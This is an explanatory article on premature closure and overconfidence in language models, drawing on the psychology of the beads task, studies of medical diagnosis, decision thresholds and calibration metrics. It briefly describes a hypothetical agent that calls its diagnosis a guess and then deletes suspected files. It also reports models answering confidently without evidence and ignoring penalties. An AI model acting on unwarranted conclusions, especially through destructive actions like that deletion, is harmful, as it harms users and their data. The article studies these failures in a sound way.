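# Jumping to Conclusions in Language Models: What It Is, How to Measure It and Whether It Matters for Safety

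## What jumping to conclusions means

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, jumps to a conclusion when it states or acts on something that its evidence does not yet support. For example, a test message to the chatbot Grok 3 described recurring hand tremors with no clear cause and no history. Grok 3 answered with a detailed list of possible causes and advice for the meantime, and only then recommended follow-up care. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) presents this reply as typical of how models answer questions that lack context but contain no obvious sign of danger.

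A shaking hand can come from caffeine, a medicine, an overactive thyroid or Parkinson's disease. Asking whether the hand shakes at rest, how long this has gone on and what else the person takes would help to tell these apart. Grok 3 went straight to an answer. A second language model, used as a grader, scored the reply against criteria written by physicians and gave it 0.08 of the available points. The researchers then added an instruction to express uncertainty when information was missing and to send urgent cases to immediate care. This time Grok 3 mentioned the causes briefly, put an examination by a healthcare provider first and explained when the tremor would be an emergency. It scored 0.75. The model had the same medical knowledge both times, but in the second reply it committed itself less on the same limited evidence.

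A reply like the first one can go wrong in this way even if every line is accurate. An unwarranted conclusion is one that a person or a model holds, states or acts on with more confidence than the available evidence and background knowledge support. Jumping to conclusions is one way to reach an unwarranted conclusion, by stopping before gathering or weighing evidence worth having. Psychologists and physicians studied this habit in people long before anyone looked for it in software, and researchers who test models have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

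### The beads task

Psychologists usually measure hasty decisions with a game that uses coloured beads. The experimenter shows the participant two jars, one with 85 pink beads and 15 green ones, and the other with 85 green and 15 pink. The experimenter then hides the jars and presents beads one at a time, apparently drawn at random from a single jar. After each bead, the participant either says which jar the beads are coming from or asks to see another. Ross, McKay and colleagues (2015) explain in *Jumping to conclusions about the beads task?* that in the classic experiment the experimenter has fixed the sequence beforehand.

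The score is the number of beads a participant sees before choosing, which psychologists call "draws to decision". By convention, a choice after one or two beads counts as jumping to conclusions. *Association Between Chronic Pain and Jumping-to-Conclusions Behaviour*, a recent study that used real beads and containers, applied the same cut-off to pain patients. Some versions also record how sure the participant feels. In one of them, *Jumping to conclusions*, participants say after every bead which jar seems more likely, how confident they are (from "guessed" to "100% confident"), and whether they want to decide now or see another bead. Confidence is separate from the decision to stop, and tests of language models also have to distinguish the two.

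The game has no single correct stopping point, and even one bead makes one jar much more likely. Whether someone counts as a "jumper" under the two-bead cut-off also depends partly on how the test is run. *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* (Klevjer and Pfuhl, 2023) compared 336 students who played under different conditions. In the plain version with beads, students who sat in a room with others were more likely to decide on the first bead than students who sat alone, although the average number of draws did not differ significantly. The students who sat alone were also paid, while the others earned course credit, so company may not fully explain the difference.

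Researchers first used the beads to study how people reason about probabilities. The version in which participants decide when to stop came out of research on delusions, which are false beliefs that a person holds firmly despite contrary evidence. Many people have odd or ambiguous experiences, such as hearing a click on the telephone line or noticing a stranger who seems to stare. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions*, a review of the research, proposes that a delusion may form when someone appraises such an experience quickly, draws a conclusion from limited evidence and never properly considers the alternatives. The beads let researchers look for that habit using neutral material, where nobody has a personal stake in the answer.

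As this account predicts, Huq, Garety and Hemsley (1988) found in *Probabilistic judgements in deluded and non-deluded subjects* that participants with delusions asked for less information, and expressed more certainty, than psychiatric patients without delusions and healthy volunteers. Dudley, Taylor and colleagues (2016) confirmed the difference between groups in *Psychosis, Delusions and the "Jumping to Conclusions" Reasoning Bias*. They pooled 55 studies and estimated that the odds of an extremely early decision were four to six times higher among people with psychosis than among the comparison groups.

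The link with delusion itself is weaker. When Ross and colleagues combined the individual records of 2,238 people, the correlation between the number of beads drawn and the number and strength of delusion-like beliefs was only −0.10. People with more or stronger delusion-like beliefs tended to draw fewer beads, as expected, but this leaves nearly all of the variation between people unexplained. Stopping early on the beads task is a real and repeatable behaviour, but it is a poor guide to what a particular person believes.

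The same behaviour occurs in people with no psychiatric diagnosis. *Jumping to Conclusions* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2021) reports five studies, which Sanchez and Dunning later described for general readers in Scientific American's *People Who Jump to Conclusions Show Other Kinds of Thinking Errors*. More than 600 members of the public watched someone fish from one of two lakes, one with mostly red fish and the other with mostly grey. The fisher caught one fish at a time until the participant felt able to say which lake it was. Some participants waited for many fish, and others decided after one or two.

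Players who stopped earlier made more errors on other tasks. They were more likely to believe medical myths and conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the Apollo moon landings were fake. They did worse on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, though ten comes to mind first. They also chose inferior bets more often. On a quiz about American civics, they overestimated their chances of being right by more than other players did, even on questions they got wrong.

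These differences remained after Sanchez and Dunning allowed for verbal intelligence and personality, and rushing through the tasks did not seem to explain them. Early and late deciders were about equally drawn to the first answer, but early deciders did less of the slower, deliberate checking that might have overturned it. In two further studies, participants learned to diagnose illnesses by trial and error. Early deciders were more confident but performed worse, partly because they built elaborate theories at the start from little or no data. Most of this evidence is correlational, so it cannot show that deciding early causes the other errors. In the last study, however, Sanchez and Dunning adapted a training programme from schizophrenia treatment to teach people to avoid jumping to conclusions, and their overconfidence in the diagnosis task fell.

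### Premature closure in medicine

Physicians call jumping to conclusions "premature closure", which means settling on a diagnosis or a plan before enough information is available. The medical literature has long listed it among the main contributors to diagnostic error. Researchers had mostly inferred it afterward, for example from incomplete lists of a patient's problems. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe it as it happened.

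Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed twelve written cases, all based on real patients with confirmed diagnoses. Each case had one version with no misleading detail, one with a striking but misleading detail at the beginning, and one with the same detail at the end. Each student saw only one version of each case. In one case, the misleading detail was that a lawyer with upper abdominal pain had had an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. He also drank heavily and had an enlarged, irregular liver, and the correct diagnosis was cirrhosis. The judges counted "recurrent prostate cancer" as the kind of error the misleading detail was likely to cause.

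The experiment tested two explanations of how a misleading cue affects diagnosis. Students should take longer if the cue makes them weigh rival diagnoses, and less time if it leads them to accept one early and pay less attention to the rest of the case. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and a computer recorded how long each student spent on each.

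| Version of the case | Diagnostic accuracy (0 to 1) | Errors that match the cue | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading cue | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Cue at the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Cue at the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

A misleading detail lowered accuracy wherever it appeared, but only an early one produced a statistically significant drop in reading time, of about a tenth. The students saw every screen, so they did not stop collecting evidence as a hasty player does in the beads task. They appear to have given less weight to evidence they already had. A definition of jumping to conclusions therefore has to cover both gathering and weighing evidence.

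Al Essa and colleagues argue that premature closure results from a physician's confidence in an early, mistaken hypothesis, and that misleading information causes the harm. They reject the common textbook view that closure is a cognitive bias, a systematic distortion in judgement. They add that physicians who know which findings separate look-alike diseases resist misleading cues, which makes knowledge a more promising remedy than general warnings against haste.

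The evidence for this sequence is only suggestive. The experiment measured time and accuracy but not how confident the students were. The researchers acknowledge that students could also have spent less time reading because they were only confirming a first idea. The instructions told students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and said that first impressions are often correct. This may have enlarged the effect.

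In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, Norman (2026) makes the more basic objection that the fall in accuracy is weak evidence of faulty reasoning. To the student, the misleading detail is one more clinical fact, and a perfectly rational reasoner would also move towards the diagnosis it suggests. Norman concedes that rational updating would not depend on where in the case the detail appears. The shorter reading times after an early misleading detail are therefore the best sign that something besides sound inference was involved.

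### From people to language models

A language model first learns patterns from a very large body of text. It repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of millions or billions of connections inside the model to improve the predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, stresses that nobody writes the resulting abilities into the program by hand. Developers then train the model further through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, people or other programs score them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If a complete answer scores higher than a question back to the user, this training will produce a model that seldom asks questions.

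Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This often improves results on mathematics, programming and science. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes models that often commit to an answer well before they finish writing the reasoning, even though the text looks like the working that led to that answer.

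A model with access to tools such as a search engine, a code editor or a patient database can take an action, read the result and choose the next action, over many steps. Developers call such a system an agent. Because an agent can gather evidence, it can also stop gathering it too soon. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which a model must, at each step, either request one item of information about a case or give its final answer. The beads task offers the same choice. One model, Kimi K2 Thinking, answered a case at the first step. It diagnosed septic shock (a life-threatening reaction to infection) caused by pneumonia. Its plan for treating the shock was appropriate, but it had requested no laboratory tests, and a blood count would have pointed to the underlying acute leukaemia.

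A language model jumps to conclusions when it commits itself on less evidence than the question calls for. The phrase describes the model's behaviour and does not assume that it is impatient or tired, as a hurried doctor might be, or that it has any human psychology. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which tested 45 models on problems that reveal cognitive biases in people, makes the same distinction by reporting "bias-consistent behavior" in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations.

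Similar behaviour in people and models may have different causes. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) found several well-known human effects in GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, including anchoring, where the first number seen influences later estimates. The paper leaves open whether patterns in language produce these effects in both people and models, or only in models, or whether the model formed abstract concepts that lead to them. Likewise, time pressure and limited working memory may explain why a person jumps to a conclusion, but claiming that either explains why a model does requires evidence from models.

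Behaviour is in any case what tests can measure, and in language models the fault takes five forms:

- A model expresses more confidence in its answers than its accuracy justifies.
- It answers a question that lacks necessary information, as Grok 3 did with the tremor.
- As an agent, it ends an investigation while useful evidence is still within reach.
- It settles on an answer before its written reasoning supports one.
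- It interprets new evidence to fit a conclusion it has already reached.

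## How an unwarranted conclusion differs from a wrong answer or a fair guess

A test that only marks answers right or wrong will miss many unwarranted conclusions, because a model can give the right answer without any evidence for it. *EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from research on depression. A model reads an interview transcript and records whether the respondent has trouble sleeping. It records no trouble, which agrees with the respondent's score on a clinical questionnaire, but the interview never covered sleep.

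Whether a conclusion is warranted depends on what the model had to go on at the time. Whether it is right depends on the facts. Variations on the sleep example give all four combinations:

| | Warranted | Unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | The respondent describes several bad nights this week. The model records a sleep problem, and the questionnaire agrees. | The interview never touches on sleep. The model records no problem, and the questionnaire happens to agree. |
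| **Wrong** | The respondent firmly denies any trouble sleeping. The model records no problem, but the questionnaire shows insomnia. | The interview never touches on sleep. The model records no problem, but the questionnaire shows insomnia. |

When a model draws a conclusion its evidence doesn't support, only luck determines whether the conclusion is right. Training that rewards the right ones and penalises the wrong ones therefore rewards luck, since the model did the same thing on the same evidence in both cases. If the model had good reason for an answer that turned out to be wrong, penalising it would teach it to distrust plain testimony.

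Xu and colleagues estimated how often correct answers lack support. Their main collection covers 343 people and eight symptoms for each, or 2,744 person-symptom pairs. A panel of language models judged whether each transcript contained enough evidence to assess the symptom. A statement counted only if it concerned the respondent (a mother's insomnia did not count), was relevant to the symptom, fell within the period the questionnaire covers, and was not later retracted. By this standard, 83% of the pairs lacked sufficient evidence.

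The researchers then tested three small models on 87 of the pairs, using four prompt styles. Depending on the model and the prompt, between 69% and 97% of the correct answers lacked sufficient support in the transcript. As a check, human annotators labelled a sample of the pairs, and rescoring against their labels lowered the average only from 82% to 79%.

These figures do not measure the rate of unwarranted conclusions. They lie on either side of the 83% for the whole collection, so they may mostly reflect how little the transcripts contain. Xu and colleagues also counted only the interview text as evidence, but a conclusion can rest on background knowledge too. If most people in such interviews sleep normally, "probably no sleep problem" is a reasonable estimate for someone who never mentioned sleep. It is not reasonable to record "no sleep problem" as a finding about that person, but a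 yes-or-no answer does not distinguish the estimate from the finding.

### Confidence, stakes and one more bead

The beads task, with its mostly pink and mostly green jars mixed 85:15, allows an exact treatment, because the player knows all the relevant probabilities. Suppose that the experimenter picks a jar by tossing a fair coin and puts each bead back after showing it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance that a pink bead came from the mostly pink jar:

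P(pink jar | one pink bead) = (0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85

After two pink beads, the probability that the jar is the pink one is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. Each pink bead multiplies the odds on the pink jar by 85/15, about 5.7, and each green bead divides them by the same number. One bead of each colour therefore brings the probability back to 0.5.

A player who sees one pink bead and reports 85% confidence has reported exactly what the evidence supports. Whether to name a jar at that point is a different question, and the answer depends on the stakes. Suppose that a right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and declining to decide scores 0. With confidence p, deciding is worth on average

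p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

This is above zero only if p is greater than 0.9. At 0.85 it comes to −0.5, so a player who can see no more beads should decline.

If another bead is available, the player can do better. The second bead will also be pink with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. Confidence then rises to 0.97, and deciding is worth about 0.70 points. If the second bead is green, confidence falls back to 0.5 and the player declines. Drawing one more bead and deciding only if it is pink is therefore worth 0.745 × 0.70, or about 0.52 points, before any charge for the bead. So 85% is a fair report of the evidence after one bead, but it is too low to act on when the player can draw another.

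The general rule follows in one step. If a right decision gains G and a wrong one loses L, deciding beats declining when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means when

p > L / (L + G)

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this threshold, with a gain of 1, to judge how language models decide. The threshold is 0.5 when the loss is 1 and 0.99 when the loss is 100. If errors carry no penalty, as in an ordinary exam, the threshold is zero and it is always worth guessing.

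The stakes also determine which evidence is worth having. Suppose a wrong decision loses only 1 point and the player must name a jar. After one pink bead, naming the pink jar earns 0.70 points on average. Drawing one more bead first also earns 0.70 on average, because a second pink bead would confirm the choice and a green one would leave the two jars equally likely. The extra bead cannot improve the decision, so it is not worth losing points to draw it.

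Physicians face the same choice with diagnostic tests. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The physician should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold and treat without further testing if it is above the higher one. A test is worth its risks if the probability falls between the two.

For some stakes, even an ideal reasoner stops almost at once. Ermakova, Gileadi and colleagues (2019), in *Cost Evaluation During Decision-Making in Patients at Early Stages of Psychosis*, used black and gold fish from two lakes, mixed 60:40 and 40:60. In the scored rounds, a correct answer earned 100 points and a wrong one lost 100. They calculated what an ideal player would do:

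- If fish are free, the ideal player looks at all 20 available and is right 83.5% of the time.
- At 5 points for each fish after the first, it stops when one colour leads by two, with 69% confidence.
- If every extra fish costs more than the one before, it guesses after the first, with 60% confidence.

Under the usual cut-off of two draws, the ideal player in the last condition counts as jumping to conclusions, so the number of draws alone is not enough to identify the fault. A tester also needs to know what the player would have had to give up for more evidence and what that evidence could have changed.

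### The amount of evidence behind a probability

One coin has never been tossed, and nothing suggests that it favours either side. A second coin has landed heads on 500 of 1,000 tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both coins, although far more is known about the second.

The economist John Maynard Keynes named this difference in *A Treatise on Probability*. For Keynes, the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while its "weight" depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes also insisted that more weight does not make a conclusion more likely to be right.

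New evidence changes the estimates for the two coins by different amounts. Suppose that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely before its first toss. If the untossed coin then lands heads once, the probability of heads on its next toss rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the other coin lands heads once more, the probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.5005.

The amount of evidence behind a 50% estimate makes no difference to an even bet on one coin toss. But it does affect whether someone can claim that the coin is roughly fair, which is warranted after 1,000 tosses but not before any. It also affects whether another toss is worthwhile. A model that reports "50%" without the evidence behind it leaves out information the user may need.

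Keynes doubted that the idea of weight had much practical use. At some point, adding weight by gathering more information is no longer worth the effort, but Keynes could see "no evident principle" for finding that point. The bead calculation supplies one when the probabilities and stakes are known, which they seldom are outside such games.

Weight also has no agreed measure, as Peden (2018) points out in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*. Peden defends a proposal by the philosopher Henry Kyburg to measure it by how imprecise the resulting probability is. On this approach, the untossed coin would get a wider range of probabilities than the tossed one.

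### Believing, saying and acting

A person's beliefs, statements and actions can each go beyond the evidence. In a language model, the closest thing to belief that researchers can measure is the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. These probabilities can be inconsistent with what the model writes, and both can be inconsistent with what it does.

Philosophers disagree about what a speaker needs before asserting something, with some requiring only belief and others requiring evidence. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested which rule language models apply to an imaginary speaker named Robin. When Robin's evidence supported a claim but she believed the opposite, the models predicted that she would assert what she believed. By the definition used here, her statement would be sincere but unwarranted. Because the test concerned an imaginary speaker, it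 does not show how the models choose their own statements.

A model can overstate a conclusion through its wording, even if it gives no number. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, point out that a model may suggest pneumonia without indicating whether the probability is 20% or 90%, and those two probabilities could mean very different things to a clinician. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) provides a checklist for explanations that models write from personal sensor data. The checklist covers treating missing data as a sign that nothing happened, drawing a broad conclusion about a person from a short period, and presenting two things that occurred together as cause and effect.

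Whether a model acts depends on its confidence and on the threshold that confidence must reach. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied the two separately in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* and found that confidence does influence what the models do. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then saw the same questions again with an option to decline. The less confident a model had been in the first round, the more likely it was to decline in the second. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also altered the internal activity associated with confidence. Raising it made the model decline less often, and lowering it made the model decline more often.

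The stakes had much less influence in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, who told ten models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, which is correct, since a penalty is not evidence about the answer. But the models also kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51%. With penalties of 10 or more, the confidence threshold for answering is at least 91%. The model's choices matched the threshold rule only 19% of the time. Applying the rule to its own stated confidence would have removed almost all of its losses.

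The two results are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues urged caution in the prompt and, in a later phase, told the models what threshold to use. Wang and colleagues left the models to work out the threshold from the penalty. Models may be able to use their confidence but fail to work out a threshold from the stakes, though the two teams used different questions and mostly different models. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested in both experiments.

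A model that declines to answer more often does not necessarily decline the questions it would get wrong. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Gemma 4 31B declined 17% of the short factual questions it had earlier answered wrongly and 14% of those it had answered correctly.

### Haste and bias

Suppose that a player already favours the pink jar, and counts each pink bead in full but gives each green bead only half its proper weight. The player watches 20 beads, 10 pink and 10 green. This evidence favours neither jar, so confidence should be 0.5. The player's odds are instead 5.7 to the fifth power, which corresponds to more than 99.9% confidence in the pink jar. The player gathered plenty of evidence, so the error comes from biased weighing rather than haste. More beads in the same even mixture would make it worse.

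A player can also be hasty without being biased. A player who names the pink jar after one bead and honestly reports 85% confidence has weighed the evidence correctly, but has still acted too soon if a wrong decision loses 9 points.

*Bayesian Approach to Belief Updating and Anxiety in the Classic Beads Task* attributes early decisions to a low threshold for deciding and to overweighting each piece of evidence. The two faults may produce the same early decision, but asking players for their confidence as well helps to tell them apart. After one pink bead, a player with a low threshold would report about 85% confidence, while one who overweights the evidence would report more.

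Ermakova and colleagues found another possible reason for stopping early. They fitted a mathematical model to the choices of 31 people with early symptoms of psychosis and 31 healthy volunteers. In the rounds where fish were free, the patients behaved as if each extra fish cost them more than it cost the volunteers. The evidence that the patients' choices were more random was marginal. An earlier study of people with long-standing schizophrenia had pointed to randomness instead, so the explanation may differ between groups of patients.

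These distinctions affect the remedy. Telling a system to gather more evidence may help if it stops too soon, but if it discounts whatever contradicts its first idea, it may just misread the new evidence too.

### Hard cases

**Strong background knowledge.** Suppose the experimenter chooses the pink jar 95% of the time and the player knows this. The player's confidence is above the 0.9 threshold before the first bead is drawn, so deciding at once is warranted. But the player must still respond to evidence. One green bead lowers confidence to about 77%, and deciding is no longer worthwhile. A model may likewise answer a familiar question immediately if its background knowledge is reliable, but that is not always the case. Gao and colleagues asked two older models how likely 660 hospital patients were to have each of three conditions. On average, the models' probabilities were barely better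 than chance at separating patients who had a condition from those who did not.

A best guess labelled as such is warranted if the stated confidence matches the evidence. "My best guess is the pink jar, at about 85%" is warranted after one pink bead, even if the jar turns out to be green, but not after one bead of each colour. The label doesn't justify acting as if the guess were known to be true, as an agent does when it calls its diagnosis of a software fault a guess and then deletes the suspected files.

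When a user needs an answer urgently, declining can do more harm than usual. Suppose that declining now loses 4 points instead of scoring 0. Naming a jar scores 10p − 9 on average, where p is the chance of being right. That is better than −4 whenever p is above 0.5, so a player who is 85% confident should name the jar. The player should still report 85% confidence, because a deadline adds no evidence. Wanting a short reply is different from urgency. A wrong answer about a tremor can harm someone who asks briefly as much as someone who asks at length, and the model can keep its reply short by asking a single question.

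**A false instruction.** Suppose the experimenter says the jars are mixed 85:15 when they are really 60:40. After two pink beads, the player reports 97%, but the correct figure for the real jars is 69%. The report is mistaken but warranted, because the player had no reason yet to doubt the instruction. An 85:15 jar would rarely produce 12 pink beads and 8 green, so after seeing that mixture the player can no longer reasonably trust the instruction.

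The same reasoning applies to an agent whose user says a folder is a spare copy and asks the agent to delete it. If the agent has already seen that no other copy exists, deletion is unwarranted despite the instruction. If it has seen no evidence either way, a quick check may still be worthwhile for the same reason as drawing a second bead, because it takes little effort and the possible loss is large.

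### Whether "enough evidence" has a neutral meaning

All of this seems to assume that there is a correct amount of confidence for any given evidence, which many philosophers deny. *Impermissive Bayesianism* defines the disputed claim, Evidential Uniqueness, as the view that for any total body of evidence, there is exactly one state of belief that anyone with that evidence should have. *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020) argues instead that the same evidence sometimes permits several rational responses. The disagreement often concerns "priors", the probabilities someone assigns before seeing the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on *Bayesian Epistemology* lists how to choose priors among the questions that divide the field.

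In the beads task, the experimenter sets the priors by tossing a coin, but no one does this for a medical question or a software fault. A developer, a user and a third party may also disagree widely about how bad the same error is, and the confidence threshold depends on whose judgement is used. The objection therefore counts against any claim that a model needed exactly 90% confidence and had only 85%.

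A tester can avoid much of the dispute by changing the evidence and watching how the model responds. Suppose one player starts out 50% confident in the pink jar and another 95%. After seeing a pink bead, they move to 85% and 99%, and they may never agree on which figure is right. But both should multiply their odds by 5.7, because that factor doesn't depend on the prior. If the experimenter then tells them to disregard the bead, both should return to their starting confidence. A player whose confidence doesn't change after that instruction was not relying on the bead, whatever their prior.

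Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, turn this idea into a measurement. They give a model the same problem with different portions of the evidence, such as a patient's history with or without the imaging results, and record how often it answers correctly with each portion. The model's confidence before answering should match that rate, and should change as much as the rate does when the evidence changes. Whether the evidence is enough therefore depends on the model too, since one model may already know what another has to look up.

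A model's confidence can match its average accuracy and still ignore the evidence. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with the imaging results and 50% of the time without them. If it always reports 70%, its confidence is correct on average over equal numbers of both cases, but it is too low with the results and too high without them. Li and colleagues show that a model's total error splits into two parts, one from its average confidence on each problem and one from not adjusting that confidence when the evidence changes. Their method trains models to reduce both. On questions that require combining several facts, it raised a score for how well confidence follows the evidence from 0.27 to 0.72 in one model, Qwen3.8-27B.

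People also seem to agree in practice more than the philosophical dispute might suggest. Xu and colleagues made controlled changes to the evidence about a symptom, for example by inserting a denial or attributing the symptom to someone else. Human annotators identified the intended effect in 80% to 92% of cases. Individual language models did so in only 4% to 28%, which is a reason for caution about using them as judges in such tests.

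This approach has limits. Someone who starts out nearly certain can't become much more certain, so a small change in confidence may be correct. With problems other than the jars, people can disagree about how confident to be at the start and how strongly a piece of evidence bears on a conclusion. A model can also adjust its confidence by the right amount whenever the evidence changes and still be too confident throughout, which researchers can detect only with questions that have known answers. How much evidence is enough also depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, and changing the evidence doesn't settle that. Researchers can specify it in advance in a test, as Wang and colleagues did, but in real use someone has to decide.

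## Calibration: checking stated confidence against accuracy

A language model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. If fewer are right, it is overconfident. A tester needs only questions with known answers and a confidence figure for each reply, so this is a practical way to look for unwarranted conclusions on a large scale.

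### Getting a confidence figure

Most testers ask the model for a number. For example, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked for a letter from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 means a random guess among the four options. This works on any model, including commercial ones whose internal calculations are secret. But the number is text that the model generates, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often the models themselves are right. The figures do look like human ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies to one set of questions. Reasoning models, which developers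 train to write a long chain of thought before answering, did so in 61%.

A second method uses token probabilities. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can read the probability of "C" at the point where the model gives its answer. Many companies do not release these probabilities, and a chain of thought distorts them. Once the model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the next "C" is almost certain, however poor the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues encountered this problem with GPT-4o and two Llama models. Token probabilities tended to be higher than the confidence these models stated, and the stated figures were often slightly better calibrated.

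Testers can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If a model gives the same date in eight replies out of ten, they put its confidence at 80%. This method doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence, but it takes more queries and misses mistakes the model makes consistently. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, put the same reasoning problems to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o five more times. Fewer than 2% of the answers changed each time, so agreement would have suggested near certainty, even though GPT-3.5's stated confidence was already about 60 percentage points above its accuracy.

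Agreement between different models can mislead in the same way. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave 41 questions to models from six companies and found that the models tended to fail on the same ones.

Most users never see a number for a model's confidence and have to judge it from wording such as "probably" or "I think". Such words are hard to score. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for converting these into probabilities. Many answers contain no hedge at all. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and published the results as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. TRT Haber's news account, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, describes chatbots that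 correctly dated England's latest major football trophy to 2025 on some days and wrongly to 2022 on others. Full Fact's chief executive said that the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone. Someone who asked only once would therefore miss the uncertainty that repeating the question would reveal.

### Scoring the figures

Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 90% confidence each time and gets seven right. The simplest score is the overconfidence gap:

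gap = average confidence − accuracy = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20

The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A negative gap would mean underconfidence. Because positive and negative errors cancel, a model that is far too confident on half the questions and far too cautious on the rest can have a gap of zero.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, avoids some of this cancelling. The tester sorts the answers into bands of confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, finds the size of the gap in each band while ignoring its sign, and averages these with more weight for fuller bands:

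ECE = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − accuracy|

In the example, every answer falls into one band, so the ECE is also 0.20.

The Brier score works on single answers. Let c be the stated confidence, and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. Each right answer given with 90% confidence contributes 0.1², or 0.01, and each wrong one contributes 0.9², or 0.81. With seven right answers and three wrong ones, the average is 0.25. If the model had stated 70% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.21.

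This is no accident of the numbers. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence c, its Brier score will on average be

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part depends only on how uncertain the answer is, so the model can't reduce it by changing its stated confidence. The first part is zero only when c equals p. The model therefore gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call any score with this property a "proper scoring rule". In the example, 0.21 of the 0.25 comes from the uncertainty of the answers and 0.04 from overconfidence.

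A model that says 70% every time has no gap, but its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to check. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and its usual measure is called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. Then

AUROC = P(the right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(the two are equal)

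An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so a model can score 1 even if every figure is 30 percentage points too high.

The four measures can disagree sharply about the same ten answers:

| Stated confidence | Gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
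| 90% on all ten | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 85% on the seven right answers, 35% on the three wrong ones | 0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 1 |

The last row is the most useful to a user, but it has the worst ECE. With a single wide band, its ECE would be zero, because its average confidence and accuracy are both 70%. ECE therefore depends on the choice of bands, which differs between studies. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten equal bands and made the Brier score their main measure, while Michael and colleagues added an eleventh band for answers at exactly 100%. For Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, Scale AI publishes a version of calibration error beside each model's accuracy but ranks the models by accuracy alone.

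### Too little change on hard questions

Michael and colleagues tested their 11 models, from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. Overall, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, but the gap varied widely between subjects. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, while all but the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

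Questions on different subjects differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a task in which they could vary difficulty and little else. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age and asks it to guess the person's age at death. The model then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the real probability. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 57% of the time on average.

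The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. With a margin of one year, their stated confidence was 34%, but the real probability was under 10%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5%, but the real probability was 92%.

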